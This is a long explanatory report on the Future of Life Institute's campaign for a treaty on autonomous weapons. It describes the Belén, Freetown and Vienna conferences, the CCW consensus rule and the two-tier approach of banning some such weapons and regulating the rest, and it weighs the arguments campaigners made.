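# The Future of Life Institute at the Belén, Freetown and Vienna conferences on autonomous weapons

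## What treaty did the Future of Life Institute want, and why was it sought outside Geneva?

Autonomous weapons systems, once a person has activated them, select targets and apply force without further human intervention. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva under an arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to discuss whether international law should limit such weapons. In 2023 and 2024 three countries held their own conferences on the subject. Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean states in Belén in February 2023. Sierra Leone hosted the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in Freetown in April 2024, and Austria hosted states from every region in Vienna at the end of that month.

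The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence, used the Belén, Freetown and Vienna conferences to argue for a legally binding instrument. Diplomats use this term for a treaty or protocol, which, unlike a declaration or code of conduct, obliges the states that join it. States have still not begun to negotiate one. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the CCW's review conference of November 2026 failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

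### What counts as an autonomous weapon

FLI takes its definition of autonomous weapons from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how such a weapon works. After a person activates it, its sensors pick up heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radar signals from the surroundings. The weapon compares these with a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The user has chosen a kind of target but does not know which particular object the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where.

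Navies have for years used one such weapon, the close-in weapon system, a gun that detects an incoming missile and fires at it while an operator watches and can break off the attack. It still belongs in the category because it can fire without anyone's approval.

With a remotely piloted drone, a person picks the target and decides to shoot. The ICRC does not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon, even if it steers itself or locks on to a target its pilot has chosen. Human control does not guarantee that a strike will be careful or that anyone will answer for a bad one. Acheson (2021), in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 12*, cites a US drone strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, and for which the US military decided to hold no one responsible. Acheson worries that accountability will be even weaker when no person has chosen the target.

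The definition is wide. It does not require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, along with some loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find something to attack). Press accounts often describe something narrower and more frightening. A Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021), described fully autonomous weapons as lacking any human-operated "kill switch", whereas the ICRC finds that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in use and can intervene, with mines an obvious exception. FLI has used both senses. Its campaign page, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, equates the term with "slaughterbots" that use AI to find and kill people, and declares that autonomous weapons "have now been used on the battlefield". That claim is beyond dispute in the wide sense,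 but the evidence for it is thinner in the narrow one. FLI conceded as much in *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), where it wrote that independently verified accounts of battlefield use were limited.

### A ban for some weapons, rules for the rest

A ban on every weapon that meets the ICRC's definition would take missile defences off warships, which almost nobody wants, so the two-tier approach bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. FLI wants to ban three kinds: systems that target humans, systems that are highly unpredictable, and systems that function beyond meaningful human control. All others would stay legal under what FLI's guide for diplomats calls "time, spatial and geographical limits". Limits on the type of target come from the ICRC's position, which FLI endorses on its campaign page.

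The ICRC adopted that position in May 2021. It has two prohibitions:

- unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons.

For the rest, it recommends a combination of limits. States could allow the weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, cap the duration, area and scale of their use, keep them away from places where civilians are present, and require a person to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

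The limits follow from the law of war, which requires a commander to judge whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, the commander must make that judgement before anyone knows what the weapon will strike. On the ICRC's reading, the commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. A commander can do that for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea for twenty minutes, but it is almost impossible for a munition that roams above a town all afternoon. Limits on time and place reduce the possible outcomes to a number a person can assess.

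Limits on targets serve a similar purpose. A warship is a military objective whatever it is doing, but a farmhouse becomes one only while soldiers are using it, and a stored profile of shapes and heat signatures is a poor way to tell whether they are. Judging whether a person is a lawful target is harder still, because a soldier gains protection the moment he surrenders or falls wounded. This is partly why the ICRC wants to rule out human targets altogether. It also objects on ethical grounds to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software.

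FLI's position is close to the ICRC's, but FLI would separately ban weapons beyond meaningful human control. The ICRC instead treats control as the purpose of its limits and as a requirement on the weapons that remain legal. The two positions could differ on a munition that hunts enemy radars over an empty stretch of sea and cannot be recalled after launch. It targets no people, and its behaviour may be quite predictable. The ICRC would regulate it and ask for supervision and a means of deactivation or, in the 2026 version of its recommendations, self-destruction "where necessary". Under FLI's wording, the munition would be illegal if launching it into a bounded area for a bounded time fell short of "meaningful" control, but neither of FLI's two short statements of the position settles whether it does. Jones (2020), in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, admitted that how to define the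 phrase "remains a topic of discussion", though its core was that a human decision must form part of any decision to take a human life. A treaty that used FLI's third category would need a definition that FLI had not supplied.

Jones's text also records an earlier and apparently harder line. In 2020 FLI called an outright, legally enforceable ban on autonomous weapons the best outcome. But Jones did not count missile defence as an autonomous weapon, because its target is not human, and also excluded drones whose operators stayed in the loop. So FLI wanted to ban roughly what it now puts in the upper tier. Moving to the two-tier approach softened its position less than it seems to, and mainly added rules for autonomous weapons aimed at vehicles, radars and other objects.

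### How one state can stop a decision in Geneva

The CCW is a framework convention with protocols on particular types of weapon. Protocol III covers incendiary weapons and Protocol IV bans blinding lasers, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would fit the structure well. The CCW's consensus rule was clearly another reason for its members to take up the subject there, according to Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Under that rule a decision passes only if no member state objects, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority.

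Deciding by consensus is a practice that the written rules do not explicitly require. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) provides only that the conference shall take decisions in accordance with Article 8 of the convention, and it sets no majority. According to the United Nations record of the meeting where the conference adopted its rules, the parties heard that they had so far worked by consensus and "had not taken any decision by vote". A committee preparing the previous review conference had recommended a nearly identical statement. Consensus lets any state block a decision, so states that benefit from this veto have good reason to keep the practice.

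For several years the rule had little effect. The members agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts followed. In 2019 the member states adopted 11 guiding principles, the main product of the talks up to then, as shown in the *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Opponents of a treaty gave up very little by accepting principles, but the rule became a problem when other states wanted to negotiate law.

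In December 2021 the expert group's Belgian chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen, proposed a draft report with two tracks, one for unacceptable systems and one for systems that states should regulate. The draft also called for a new group to start work in 2022 with a mandate to "negotiate an instrument". That content was removed on the last day of the meeting. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* names the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia among the small group of states that used the consensus rule against it. Stop Killer Robots is the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, so it is a party to the dispute, but Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, also named these four governments, along with Israel, as opponents of a ban.

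The experts therefore recommended no new mandate and left the question to the Sixth Review Conference, the five-yearly meeting that could set one. Delegates there worked out a compromise behind closed doors. Under the new text, the group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", with no mention of negotiating a treaty. Acheson reports that nearly every delegation that spoke regretted the text and said it would accept it only in a spirit of compromise.

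Formally, the majority could have used its own veto. But if a state such as Austria had blocked the weak mandate, the likely result was no mandate at all, which the opponents of a treaty could accept far more easily than Austria could. Because a veto can only preserve the status quo, giving one to every state mostly helps those that want no change. Austria's delegate recognized this problem and called the logic of "something being better than nothing" unconvincing, but the conference adopted the weak mandate anyway. The US delegation answered that disappointment is not failure, and that multilateralism means continuing to work until there is consensus. That is a fair description of diplomacy when all sides want some agreement, but it fits less well where several of them consider existing law sufficient.

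The consensus rule can also block much smaller steps than a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) recounts that at the same conference, Russia and Cuba blocked an Irish proposal to hold informal consultations on incendiary weapons. Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) describes how Russia alone forced the November 2024 annual meeting to proceed informally, by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure without restrictions on observers.

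### After the Sixth Review Conference

UNODA records that the failed conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021, under French chairmanship, and press reports from that week agree. FLI's guide places it in December 2022 and says regional meetings outside the CCW followed at once. The error makes the turn away from Geneva look faster than it was, because the Belén meeting came fourteen months after the failed conference, not two.

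As soon as the Review Conference closed, Human Rights Watch recommended either a process under the General Assembly or a stand-alone one like those that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The expert group resumed under its weak mandate within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Stars and Stripes' *Future of warfare could be a lot more grisly than Ukraine* (2022) quotes a Ukrainian diplomat accusing the Russian representative of "the blackmailing of all of us". In October 2022 seventy states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly, where no single government has a veto.

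FLI had already reached a similar view by June 2020, when Jones predicted that the CCW would deliver "incremental progress at best" and suggested working in other international forums as well. By August 2024 FLI counted 119 states in favour of negotiating a legally binding instrument, 10 against and 59 undeclared. The 119 included China, which had endorsed negotiations "if and when conditions are ripe", and Belgium, which had promised to keep working inside the CCW. A state could support a treaty without supporting a move away from Geneva, and FLI had to argue for that move in Vienna.

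### FLI's campaign and Anna Hehir's team

FLI was founded in May 2014, the month of the first CCW expert meeting on autonomous weapons, and became involved in the issue through AI researchers. In July 2015 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had helped organise the letter and that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people had signed it. FLI now puts the total at 34,378. The letter called for an international ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

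Two years later FLI made *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons spreading without restraint. It was released in November 2017, and delegates could see it that month at a CCW meeting in Geneva. In *Our history*, FLI claims more than 100 million views across channels. A pledge followed in 2018 and has 5,218 signatories, who agreed that the decision to kill a person should "never be delegated to a machine". These figures show reach among scientists and the public but are little evidence of influence on governments. The four governments that Stop Killer Robots named in December 2021 had by then had years to take notice of the film and the pledge.

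From 2020 FLI also worked inside the UN system, as a "co-champion" for AI in the Secretary-General's plan for digital cooperation. Its *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022* reports that FLI hosted a consultation on AI and peace in September 2020, addressed an Austrian intergovernmental conference on human control of weapons, and took part in both the 2021 expert sessions and the Sixth Review Conference. It could not vote or veto there. The 2006 draft rules let non-governmental organisations attend public meetings, submit papers and speak if invited.

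FLI also saw the treaty as practice for controlling more advanced AI. Jones argued that if states could not prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons, it was nearly impossible to see how they would avoid a reckless race towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. This helps to explain why FLI, whose main concern is advanced AI, has a dedicated team working on a conventional arms treaty.

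Anna Hehir runs that team. She previously spent six years at Australia's foreign ministry, where she was a policy officer at the embassy in France, and also worked at the UN disarmament office in Geneva. The Future of Life Institute's *Anna Hehir* lists her as Program Manager for Autonomous Weapons Systems. She later became Head of Military AI Governance, the title given in Tech Policy Press' *Anna Hehir*.

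In February 2024, a year after the Belén conference and two months before those in Freetown and Vienna, FLI launched two tools for the campaign. The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter, written by Hehir and her colleague Maggie Munro, covers policymaking and weapons technology each month. Autonomous Weapons Watch is a public database of weapons that companies are developing or selling. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024), it is intended for the general public, journalists and policymakers. FLI chooses entries for how alarming they are ("the scariest autonomous weapons in production"), so the database can show that such products exist, but not how common they are or whether armies use them without human approval.

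## What did the institute do in Belén and Freetown, and what did the governments adopt?

### Belén, 23 and 24 February 2023

Costa Rica organised its conference with FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. Some accounts place the meeting in San José, others in Heredia or Belén. These all refer to the same place, since Belén is a canton of Heredia province just outside San José.

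Thirteen governments from outside the region came as observers. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, written by two members of Human Rights Watch, lists them as Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Russia and the United States had both helped to remove the negotiating mandate from the Geneva draft in December 2021. The final text in Costa Rica did not need their consent.

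The number of states behind that text is less clear. The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023) reports that representatives of 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries made the call, and most other accounts give the same number. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) also attributes the communiqué to 33 states but lists only 29 participants from the region. The region has 33 sovereign states, and the four missing from the list are Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Probably 29 governments sent delegations and the communiqué was issued in the name of the whole region. None of these accounts explains whether or how the other four governments agreed to it. Just Security wrote more cautiously that "over 30 States" had adopted it.

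Many of these governments already wanted a treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 125 states, had called for one, and a group of states had submitted a draft Protocol VI on autonomous weapons to the CCW. But the meeting did bring in governments that had been left out of the Geneva talks. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) points out that some Caribbean states have no seat in the CCW, and credits the conference with making it normal to work on the issue outside it. Article 36 is a British group that campaigns for the treaty, so it had reason to praise the conference.

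When a journalist asked about the communiqué, the US State Department repeated that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument (*State Department response to Breaking Defense*, 2023). A week before the conference, the United States had instead proposed a non-binding declaration on military AI.

### Tegmark in Costa Rica, Hehir in The Hague

FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, made a statement at the Belén conference in Costa Rica. The Future of Life Institute's *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023) includes a recording of the statement but no written summary of his argument. In the newsletter, FLI called the conference a "unique attempt" to build support for a treaty while "gradually sidelining the UN forum in Geneva", where a small minority used vetoes to prevent progress.

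FLI's account of the Belén conference does not mention Anna Hehir, though she may have helped to prepare Tegmark's visit. The newsletter mentions her for an event a week earlier. On 16 February, she and Mark Brakel, later FLI's director of policy, hosted a panel with the computer scientist Stuart Russell at a summit in The Hague on responsible military use of AI.

Other campaigners were there in much greater numbers. The Stop Killer Robots coalition held its own global meeting, "The Digital Dehumanisation Conference", in Costa Rica from 20 to 22 February, and many of its members stayed on. Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Representative Speaks at Conference on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) records that Hayato Yamashita, who works for the Buddhist organisation, attended both meetings and was among the civil society speakers on 24 February. Human Rights Watch had a place on an expert panel, where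 Docherty discussed two types of weapon, those that target people and those that apply force without meaningful human control (*Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). FLI also wants to ban both. A delegate who left Belén persuaded on either point could have got the idea from Docherty, the Red Cross or Tegmark, and had most likely heard it before.

FLI's phrase about sidelining Geneva described the effect it hoped the conference would have, but the governments did not put it that way. The last of the communiqué's commitments, as paraphrased in The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons*, is to continue regional talks to develop recommendations for the CCW and other multilateral forums, so the governments probably did not mean to abandon Geneva. Some delegations did want to go further. According to Just Security,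 Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed the idea of acting in other venues, notably the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) likewise welcomed a "decision to work in alternative forums". But the text that all the governments could accept kept the CCW and added other forums.

Governments had to give up little to sign up to the Belén text, since they could keep their veto at the CCW in Geneva. Cuba, for example, attended the conference even though it had joined Russia in blocking informal CCW talks on incendiary weapons in December 2021.

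### Freetown, 17 and 18 April 2024

Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago and the Philippines held meetings later in 2023. Sierra Leone then organised the first such meeting in Africa. Its foreign ministry worked with the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law (CARL), a Sierra Leonean civil society group, and its diplomats in Geneva did much of the preparation. The Calabash Newspaper's *Freetown to Host Inaugural ECOWAS Summit on Autonomous Weapons Security* (2024) describes a session on 4 April at which the Sierra Leonean mission briefed the Geneva ambassadors of other ECOWAS states. According to the Permanent Mission of Sierra Leone in Geneva's *President Bio Hosts ECOWAS Conference* (2024), the conference's main aim was to establish a common regional position.

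President Julius Maada Bio opened the conference. In *Keynote Address by His Excellency Brigadier General (Retired) Dr. Julius Maada Bio*, Bio (2024) gave some reasons that any supporter of a treaty might give. He called the prospect of machines taking life-and-death decisions "deeply troubling", and said that it is unclear who would answer for them and that states may race to build ever more advanced systems. He added that Sierra Leone did not oppose technology as such, and pointed to its government directorate for science and innovation.

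Bio, whose country had lived through a civil war, was alarmed by the "ease of replication and transfer" of autonomous weapons, because insurgents, terrorists and criminals could acquire them and use them against already fragile governments. He also wanted West African states to help write the rules, so that they would "not be mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries" of norms made by others.

Sierra Leone's ambassador in Geneva, Lansana Gberie, raised a different danger, telling the BBC that his country could not fully defend itself against powerful forces on its own. *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa* (2024), a Global Issues interview on the conference, expands on this concern, describing how heavily armed states could use autonomous weapons to inflict violence with impunity. It also describes ECOWAS governments' hope that a treaty would stop the most militarised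 countries from pulling further ahead.

A treaty would work differently against these two dangers. Insurgents do not join treaties, so a treaty could affect them only by stopping states and companies from making certain weapons or letting insurgents get them. That would help with factory-made systems, but much less with anything a competent amateur can assemble from a commercial drone and some software. As these weapons become easier to copy, Bio has more to fear and a treaty can do less about it. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has almost ended the open trade in manufactured mines, but armed groups in the Sahel still plant improvised ones.

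The treaty binds a powerful state only if that state joins. The United States and Russia were the two governments least likely to do so, and the Institute for Security Studies' *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?* describes Africa's foreign arms suppliers as "not keen on restricting killer robots". A treaty without them could still make using the weapons more politically damaging. That would help a small state somewhat, but it would provide much less protection than Gberie was asking for.

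### What FLI's "support" for Freetown amounted to

Hehir went to Freetown, and the best evidence is her team's newsletter. Munro and Hehir (2026), in *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!*, describe its readers as mainly policymakers, journalists and diplomats. In the first issue, of 28 March 2024, they publicised the Freetown conference and linked to its website. In the 10 May issue, they reported that Hehir and Brakel had been "on the ground" there, described the opening, quoted Bio's speech, and wrote that diplomats and experts had drawn inspiration from the Belén communiqué.

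They also listed participants' concerns about West Africa: the spread of the weapons, their use by armed groups in the Sahel, and recognition software trained mainly on pictures of white soldiers. Software makes more mistakes with the kinds of people who rarely appear in its training data, which matters if a weapon has to tell a fighter from a bystander. Better data might reduce the errors, while FLI's proposed ban on weapons that target people would remove the problem.

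The newsletter does not mention Hehir or Brakel speaking from the platform, so most of what is known about the work of Hehir's team in Freetown is publicity beforehand, attendance, and a report afterwards. In that report, Munro and Hehir also offered to comment on submissions that governments and others were preparing for the UN Secretary-General. Such help could matter to a small foreign ministry, but they did not say whether anyone had accepted it. Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect* reports that the organisation's managing director, Richard Moyes, sat on an expert panel and talked about a treaty combining prohibitions and regulations, the two-tier approach that FLI also favours.

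FLI's general newsletter, *Building Momentum on Autonomous Weapons*, claimed a little more. Sent out the month after the conference, it said FLI was "proud to have supported and attended this important meeting". It did not specify the support, which could have meant paying for part of the conference, covering travel, lending experts or advising on the text. Hehir and Munro, writing the same month, describe attending and mention no other support. Bio thanked Sierra Leone's Geneva mission, the foreign ministry and CARL, which he called "our Civil Society partner", but not FLI.

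Bio did not mention FLI in his speech, which suggests that it was not one of the organisers. FLI may still have contributed, since presidents often leave sponsors out of speeches. Unless FLI or the Sierra Leonean government publishes the details, the form and size of the support remain unknown, and it would be wrong to credit FLI with funding the conference or shaping its outcome.

### The two communiqués side by side

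In the Belén communiqué, the states agreed to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument". In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), the representatives committed to "support the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons systems. Both groups called for two tiers of rules, prohibitions and regulations.

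| | Belén, February 2023 | Freetown, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| In whose name | 33 Latin American and Caribbean states, by most accounts | "Representatives of ECOWAS Member States", with no list |
| Main commitment | Collaborate to promote urgent negotiation | Support urgent negotiation |
| Subject of the treaty | "Autonomy in weapons systems" | "Autonomous weapons systems" |
| Forum for negotiations | Not chosen; the CCW and "other multilateral fora" both mentioned | Not chosen |
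| Deadline | None | None |
| Next step in the region | More talks, leading to possible recommendations | Work towards a common regional position |

The similarity extends beyond the main sentence. In both texts the states also promise to advance common positions and to work with international organisations, civil society and academia. The Freetown communiqué cites the Belén one by name, and its drafters evidently had a copy. Reaching Critical Will's *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), which appeared the day after the conference, quotes the Freetown text as referring to "ethical perspectives". The Belén sentence uses the same phrase, but the published Freetown communiqué has "ethical principles". This may be a trace of the borrowing, and perhaps Reaching Critical Will had an earlier draft.

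A government that promises to "promote" or "support" negotiations is promising to argue for them, and it could keep that promise for years just by making speeches in Geneva. Neither communiqué's main sentence obliges a state to vote for negotiations in the General Assembly, attend them, or join the resulting treaty, and the communiqués have no legal force. The treaty's supporters can still quote them to any government from the two regions that later hesitates.

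The Freetown communiqué leaves out the 2026 deadline, which looks deliberate, or at least convenient. Bio had told the conference that the UN Secretary-General wanted negotiations concluded by 2026, but the communiqué notes the Secretary-General's call to finalise negotiations without giving the year. Munro and Hehir had written in March that states which actually want progress "understand that a treaty will be negotiated outside of the CCW". The commitments made in Freetown three weeks later included no such understanding about the forum.

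The two texts also leave open which weapons to ban. In the Freetown preamble, the representatives express concern about deadly force used without meaningful human control, which comes close to FLI's demand for a ban on weapons beyond such control. Otherwise the preamble only notes the Secretary-General's formula, which would prohibit weapons that no human controls or oversees "and which cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law". Read strictly, this formula would ban only weapons that meet both conditions. The text contains no ban on targeting people, the one FLI demand that would have addressed the worry about training data.

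In at least one place, the Freetown communiqué's wording is closer to that of Stop Killer Robots than to FLI's. Its preamble warns that technology may foster "digital dehumanization", the term the coalition had used as the title of its Costa Rican meeting. This is weak evidence of the coalition's influence, because the phrase was widely used by 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué* does not claim that the coalition drafted any of the text. The demand for a legally binding instrument was also older than the lobbying in Freetown. The communiqué recalls that the African Group had called for one in Geneva in 2021.

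### Who stood behind the Freetown text

Munro and Hehir wrote that Sierra Leone had succeeded in bringing ECOWAS states to a "common regional position in support of a treaty". The communiqué's wording is more tentative. In the last of its four commitments, the representatives endorse "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position", and then describe that position as already articulated in the communiqué. This circular wording may be a compromise between delegations that thought they had just agreed a position and others that did not want to be bound by one.

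There was good reason for caution, because the military governments of Mali and Niger had voted against the 2023 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which Sierra Leone had co-sponsored. In January 2024, Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. Their departure took effect only a year later, so the phrase "ECOWAS Member States" still formally covered them in April 2024.

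Mali also had a practical interest in the subject. Munro and Hehir reported in March 2024 that it had received Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones. They correctly described the drone as non-autonomous, though they named STM as its maker instead of Baykar. The kind of treaty FLI wants would not restrict remotely piloted drones, but a government that fights insurgents with imported drones might be wary of agreeing to limits on their successors.

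The Freetown communiqué has no signatures and names no participating state except the host country. It therefore does not establish whether Mali or Niger sent delegates or, if they did, whether those delegates agreed to the text. Headlines such as "ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué" accurately describe the conference, but they do not show that either government had reversed the position it took in New York. Each government's own votes and statements are better evidence of whether it supports a treaty.

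## What did the institute argue in Vienna, and how well do the arguments hold up?

### Two days at the Hofburg

Eleven days after the Freetown conference ended, Austria opened a far larger one at the Hofburg Palace in Vienna. Austria later told the United Nations that over 1,000 participants had come, including delegates from 144 states. Munro and Hehir also used the figure of over 1,000, while FLI's monthly newsletter put attendance at "900+". The lower figure probably dates from the first morning, when the Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, welcomed "900+ guests from 142 states" in a post that DailyAI reproduced.

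Alexander Kmentt, Austria's top disarmament official, designed the conference. At a webinar two weeks before it, he explained that he wanted a broader discussion than the CCW's expert group could hold, with more states and more of civil society (VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024)). The programme had two panels of ministers and senior officials, then four expert panels on the future of conflict, law, ethics, and relations between people and technology.

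FLI was much more prominent in Vienna than in Freetown. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists three FLI speakers, more than for any other non-governmental organisation. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian technology investor and FLI co-founder, gave the keynote and sat on the first high-level panel, although the programme billed him as a co-founder of a Cambridge research centre. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and FLI's executive director, joined the second high-level panel, alongside the UN's disarmament chief and the foreign ministers of Albania and Sierra Leone. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs FLI's Futures Program, spoke on the last expert panel. The conference outline, *Humanity at the Crossroads*, says that panel covered arms races, the spread of the weapons to terrorists and lessons from civilian AI. FLI's newsletter mentions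 that Javorsky took part but not what she argued, so FLI's case has to be judged mainly on what Tallinn and Aguirre said.

Hehir is not on the list of speakers, and her team's documented work was informal lobbying followed by publicity. She and Munro describe two days of "panels, side events, and hallway chats" about the need for a treaty, but don't name anyone they talked to. Afterwards FLI recommended the conference's final document to its subscribers as a basis for submissions to the UN Secretary-General, due by 25 May.

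### A summary instead of a communiqué

Kmentt announced before the conference that there would be no negotiated outcome document. Instead, according to Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous weapons systems current international discussions*, Austria issued a chair's summary, which Kmentt read out at the end. In it, Austria affirmed a "strong commitment to work with urgency" for an international legal instrument.

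Austria probably wrote the summary itself because of who attended. Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan all spoke in Vienna, and a communiqué in the name of everyone present would have needed their agreement. That would have recreated the problem Austria was trying to escape. In its own summary, Austria could describe the majority's view in strong terms.

The drawback was that the summary committed no other government to anything. A UN working group on emerging technologies, which met in New York that same month, also ended with a chair's summary. UNDC Working Group II's *Chair's summary* (2024) is an "informal document" that records the chair's understanding, "without prejudice to the position of any State". Campaigners can remind a government of what it promised if it joined the Belén communiqué, but not if it only attended the Vienna conference. DailyAI missed this difference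 when it reported that "the group" had affirmed the commitment. Munro and Hehir understood it, since they wrote that states "are now encouraged to endorse this document", which would be unnecessary if attending counted as endorsement.

Austria's summary of the conference was close to FLI's position but softer. *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024) reports that Austria found a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully or are ethically unacceptable and regulate the rest. FLI wants an outright ban on weapons that target people. The summary calls targeting people "a most pressing ethical issue", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*, but states can agree with that and still disagree about what to do.

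### Would more accurate weapons spare civilians?

In his keynote, Tallinn warned delegates not to trust anyone who promises precise and predictable AI weapons, because AI already makes strange mistakes: a camera system mistook a referee's bald head for the football, and self-driving cars have killed pedestrians because they did not recognise jaywalking. He also argued that fixing the mistakes would not help, because weapons that could distinguish perfectly between people would make it "significantly easier to carry out genocides and targeted killings" of people with particular characteristics.

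Both of his examples come from civilian systems. They are good evidence that recognition software can fail in ways its makers did not expect, but they are little help in estimating how often a military system would fail.

Someone who favours autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers also get tired, frightened and vengeful, and they shoot civilians by mistake and sometimes on purpose. If machines did so less often, a ban on weapons that target people would lead to more civilian deaths. In its guide for diplomats, the Future of Life Institute accepts that more sophisticated weapons may comply better with the law of war, but only after a "potentially lengthy transition period" of indiscriminate attacks.

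In the guide, FLI responds by pointing to speed and scale. It cites a war game by RAND, an American think tank, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One war game is weak evidence about real crises, but the underlying logic is sound, because civilian deaths depend on the number of strikes as well as the error rate. If a new weapon halves the share of strikes that kill civilians by mistake but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half.

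Neil Renic, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, gave what is probably a better reply on one of the expert panels. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life* quotes Renic's worry that someone will hard-code "military-age male" into a weapon as the description of an enemy. Such a weapon could recognise military-age men without error and still kill many civilians. Better sensors would not solve this problem, because accuracy measures how well the weapon matches its target profile, not whether the profile picks out lawful targets.

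Tallinn's point about genocide is also relevant here, because a more accurate weapon carries out its user's intentions more faithfully, whether the user is an army that wants to spare civilians or a militia that wants to kill one ethnic group. One objection is that genocide is already illegal and people who commit it will ignore another treaty. Genocide also doesn't require AI, and many of the killers in Rwanda used machetes. But the killing in Rwanda needed a very large number of participants, and FLI fears that autonomy would let one person do what once took a crowd. As with the insurgents Bio feared, a treaty would help mainly against weapons that have to be bought.

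Tallinn's two claims together imply that FLI would reject any weapon that targets people, however accurate it was. This position is consistent, but no test result could change it, because FLI objects to the practice itself. It also leads to some odd results. Renic conceded that an autonomous weapon might be less troubling at sea, far from civilians, if it were identifying uniformed enemies on the deck of a ship, but FLI's ban would cover that weapon too.

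### A treaty without the states that build the weapons

Aguirre told the second high-level panel that the CCW process was "a dead end" because Russia and others would use the consensus rule to block any meaningful measure. He wanted states to negotiate a new treaty in the UN General Assembly. Tallinn called the CCW "completely paralysed", according to Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons*. The chair of the CCW's expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also spoke and thanked Austria for an "important and timely conference" (in den Bosch, in *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*).

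Two further arguments for the General Assembly are unrelated to the veto. The first is that it has 193 members, while the CCW has 127. The second is its wider scope. Human Rights Watch points out in *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024) that the CCW deals with the conduct of war, whereas the Assembly could also consider human rights, policing, arms races and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. The CCW talks in Geneva are therefore poorly suited to two of FLI's main worries, genocide and proliferation.

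Klare judged that most participants in Vienna favoured leaving the CCW, and named Austria, Brazil, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa among the states that echoed Aguirre. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States still thought the CCW was the right forum. Klare's first group may be less united than it looks, because it also includes Belgium, which had promised to keep working inside the CCW.

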